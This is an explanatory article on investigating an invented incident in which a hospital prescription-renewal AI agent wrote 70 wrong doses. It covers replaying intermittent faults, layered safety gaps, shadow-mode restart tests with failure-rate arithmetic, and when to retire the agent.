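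Investigations of AI errors in patient records are only beginning, so a hospital investigating its own agent will find few earlier cases for comparison. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found in 2026 that AI scribes were recording wrong drugs and diagnoses. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 such tools were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. HSSIB opened an investigation of AI note-taking in hospitals the same month. *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (HTN, 2026) quotes HSSIB's concern that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature.

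### Duke's review and the usual method

For serious events, a hospital's ordinary safety review is usually a root-cause analysis, in which reviewers examine why each step went wrong. HSE's *Incident Management Framework* makes this review part of a six-step process that starts with a culture of safety and ends with monitoring the improvements. Joyce and colleagues report that Duke Health keeps the ordinary process and adds people who know the AI tool.

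| Stage | HSE | What Duke adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Staff identify the incident, act at once and report it | An AI flag on the ordinary safety report |
| First assessment | Staff place it in one of three categories, from minor to extreme | A clinical reviewer for AI also records harm that could have happened |
| Analysis | A review looks at what happened and why | The clinical reviewer, a central monitor from the AI governance team and the tool's two owners take part |
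| Improvement | The service plans changes and monitors them | The owners make the changes; dashboards track repeated events |

Duke keeps a separate list of concerns that aren't safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use or doesn't fit the workflow. An investigator could check these concerns for early warnings, such as a complaint that the medicine list was confusing.

Duke's design is sensible because staff have only one form to learn. But everything after the report depends on someone ticking the AI flag, and the VA's experience suggests that people often won't suspect AI. A hospital could set the flag automatically whenever the patient's chart shows a recent action by an agent. Joyce and colleagues don't report how many events Duke has reviewed this way or how often it found the cause.

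The usual method also tends to examine cases one at a time. Kim, Harnick and colleagues (2026), in *Utilization of GPT for Enhanced Safety and Quality Review in Healthcare*, warn that this can miss themes shared by several cases. When investigating an agent, comparing cases is the most productive part of the analysis.

Suppose 68 of the 70 wrong doses match a stopped prescription for the same medicine. The other two patients have no stopped prescriptions, but each takes one medicine at two active doses, 5 milligrams in the morning and 10 at night, and the agent renewed one order at the other's dose. So the agent picks the wrong line whenever a medicine appears twice, whether or not one of the prescriptions has been stopped.

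The renewals that went right support this:

| What the agent read | Renewals | Wrong doses |
|---|---|---|
| One active and one stopped order for the medicine | 1,400 | 68 (4.9%) |
| Two active orders for the medicine | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| One order for the medicine | 12,560 | 0 |

If the vendor had only removed stopped prescriptions from the list, the two-dose patients would have stayed at risk.

AI may help with some of this work. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four language models written accounts of 19 radiotherapy incidents and asked them for root causes, lessons and actions. But people had already written those accounts. After an agent incident, much of the difficulty is producing a correct account from the traces.

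### When the fault doesn't repeat

An investigator who repeats the request to the agent will probably see a correct dose. If release 4.3 picks the wrong line 5% of the time, a single replay has a 95% chance of showing no fault. The investigator would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.95^59).

The technical owner needs to replay each case many times on a test system that can't send anything to a pharmacy. The test charts have to match the real ones as they stood before the agent changed them, and the other software should return the same answers as it did that day.

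In the invented investigation, the team replays each of the 70 affected charts 100 times, and does the same with 70 charts that also listed a medicine twice but that the agent handled correctly. If both groups fail about 5% of the time, the errors are largely due to chance, and any patient whose chart lists a medicine twice could have been affected. If the first group fails nearly every time and the second never does, something else in the affected charts, which the team has not yet found, triggers the fault.

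Suppose the errors turn out to be chance. The team can then change one part at a time. Release 4.3 brought new code and a new AI model, so there are four combinations to test, each with 7,000 replays of the affected charts:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Release 4.2 code | 0 wrong doses | 0 wrong doses |
| Release 4.3 code | 14 wrong doses | 352 wrong doses |

The new code made the error possible, perhaps by presenting the medicine list differently, and the new model made it 25 times as common. Restoring the old code removes the fault in this test, but restoring only the old model would still leave some wrong doses, so the vendor could not fairly put all the blame on the company that supplies the model.

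Syed and colleagues point out that an agent's errors compound over a sequence of steps. Investigators should therefore look for the earliest step that went wrong. If an agent cancels the wrong visit because it picked the wrong patient two steps earlier, adding a check on cancellations would not fix how the agent picks patients.

### Causes outside the model

Even a complete explanation of the wrong line wouldn't explain why 70 patients got a wrong dose. Hashimoto and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when gaps in several layers of protection line up, at the developer, the institution and the user. The invented hospital had gaps in most of its layers:

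- Permissions: the agent's login could change a dose, although its task never required it.
- Updates: the vendor installed release 4.3 without notice, and nothing in the hospital's systems rejected an unapproved version.
- Detection: no rule compared the new dose with the old one.
- Workflow: pharmacists couldn't see that software had written the prescription, so a changed dose looked like a doctor's decision.
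- Staffing: the clinician who normally reads a sample of renewals was on leave, and nobody took over.

For each gap, the team can ask whether closing it would have prevented the event or only shortened it. Narrower permissions or a dose rule would have prevented all 70 errors, while a reviewer would have shortened the event by a few days.

Eren Akgün and Akgün apply similar reasoning to an invented case in which a junior clinician changes a patient's medicine because of an AI drug-interaction alert, and the audit trail shows that the clinician skipped the check hospital policy required. They treat this as a failure of governance as well as an individual error. That seems right if the hospital gave the clinician no time or no way to do the check. If the clinician had the time and means, and colleagues routinely did the check, the individual explanation is stronger.

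### Making a change that lasts

The recommendations made after an investigation often fail to fix the problem. HSSIB's *Patient safety issues associated with electronic patient record (EPR) systems* (2025) reviewed 63 of HSSIB's own investigation reports from 2018 to 2025 and found that risks from EPR systems persisted despite national recommendations, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to patient safety, watchdog warns*. In one case, a four-year-old girl was prescribed the wrong dose of a blood thinner.

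Changes that make an error impossible are generally stronger than those that ask people to be careful. For the renewal agent, the strongest change would be a renewal function with no field for the dose. The next strongest would be a rule in the integration layer that blocks changed doses. An email reminding pharmacists to check renewals is the weakest, but it is the quickest and might be useful for a week while the IT team builds the rule.

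The hospital should test the change by trying to reproduce the incident. The technical owner replays the affected charts with the faulty release and confirms that the rule blocks every wrong dose and still allows correct renewals.

### Tests before a restart

Joyce and colleagues advise that changes to an AI tool, or to the plan for managing its risks, may call for a new review. After a serious incident, it is safest for the hospital to treat a restart as the launch of a new agent.

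Another run in shadow mode can show how often the repaired agent still fails. If it fails at a rate p, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So after 30,000 cases without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 cases. At 2,000 renewals a day, 30,000 cases take 15 days.

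| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Days in shadow mode | Wrong renewals a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 0.3 | 3,650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 730 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 | 73 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 | 7 |

An agent that passes the 15-day test could still write up to 73 wrong renewals a year. Ruling out a much lower rate would take months, so the dose rule has to stay in place after the restart, however well the agent does in shadow mode.

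If the agent fails once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital would need about 47,000 cases in all. If the vendor then changes the agent to fix the failure, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier cases tested a different version. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only 70%, the test takes 21 days instead of 15.

Once the team knows which cases are risky, it can test for this fault faster. About one renewal in ten involves a medicine that appears twice on the list. If the agent handles 3,000 such renewals without an error, the fault probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, or about 1 in 10,000 of all renewals. The team learns little about other faults from this test, so the agent still needs the longer run.

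Renewing prescriptions by hand during the 15-day test would add 100 hours of work a day. Clinics have only 40 spare staff hours a day, so a backlog would grow from the first day and they would start missing deadlines after a week. They could instead let the agent draft renewals during the test, with the dose rule on and a clinician approving each draft. This would cut the extra work to about 17 hours a day, and the drafts would count as test cases.

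### Deciding on a restart

Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend setting thresholds in advance. That is good advice for a restart, because by the second week the clinics will have a backlog and the vendor will be asking for a date. The invented hospital's criteria are:

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The look-back is complete | Staff have reached all 70 patients, or recorded every attempt and who will keep trying |
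| The team understands the fault | It can make the fault appear and disappear on the test system |
| A control outside the agent blocks the same harm | The control stops a deliberately wrong renewal every morning |
| The agent passes in shadow mode | 30,000 clean cases on the exact version that will run |
| Staff can stop it again | On-call staff pass a new drill |
| Both owners and the governance team agree | Signed decision with reasons |

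The second criterion is the most debatable. Some faults are never fully explained, and a strict rule could keep a useful agent off forever. If the EHR can't accept a changed dose, the hospital could reasonably restart the agent without knowing why it changed doses. But whatever caused the changes might also affect something nobody is checking, so the hospital should limit the agent to drafts, or to renewals where a mistake would do little harm.

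Eren Akgün and Akgün suggest asking whether staff can undo an AI-informed decision that turns out to be wrong. The same question can guide the order in which an agent's tasks restart. Tasks that staff can easily reverse, such as moving a routine appointment, can restart first, and tasks they can't reverse should restart last.

The renewal agent can also return in stages, handling one clinic for two days, a quarter of requests for a week, and then all requests. At 5% of normal volume it handles 100 renewals a day, so a fault that affects one in 200 would appear about every two days. These small stages mostly test whether the stop control, the hand-overs and the clinics' queues work, and the shadow run is much better at finding rare errors.

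### When to retire the agent

Some agents should not be restarted after an incident. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a hospital that fails to withdraw a poorly performing AI system may breach its duty to provide safe equipment. Even regulated products are sometimes withdrawn. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices (4.8%) were recalled.

A second serious incident with an unrelated cause is a strong reason to retire an agent, because it suggests that the hospital is finding the agent's faults only when they affect patients. A hospital also has a strong reason to retire an agent if the vendor won't identify its versions or keep them fixed between tests, because the software may have changed since it handled cases correctly in shadow mode.

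Sometimes the checks needed for safety use up the time the agent saves. The renewal agent saves 100 staff hours a day, and would still save 80 if clinicians approved every renewal (17 hours) and reviewed a daily sample of 100 (3 hours). For an agent that drafts replies to patients, the checks may take more time than the agent saves. If a clinician needs two minutes to write a reply and 90 seconds to check a draft, the agent saves 30 seconds per reply. Adding a second reader who takes a minute would make each reply take 30 seconds longer than it would without the agent.

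The hospital should also ask whether the job needs an AI agent. Much of a routine renewal is copying the last prescription and checking the date of a lab test. Ordinary software can do both, and it picks the same line from the same list every time. If it could handle 1,500 of the 2,000 daily renewals, clinicians could do the other 500 in a combined 25 hours.

To retire an agent, the technical owner has to disable its logins, cancel its scheduled jobs and have the vendor return or delete patient data once investigators no longer need it. The hospital should keep the agent's traces for as long as a patient might ask about a prescription. The inventory should list the agent as retired and give the reason, so that another department doesn't later buy the same product without knowing what happened.
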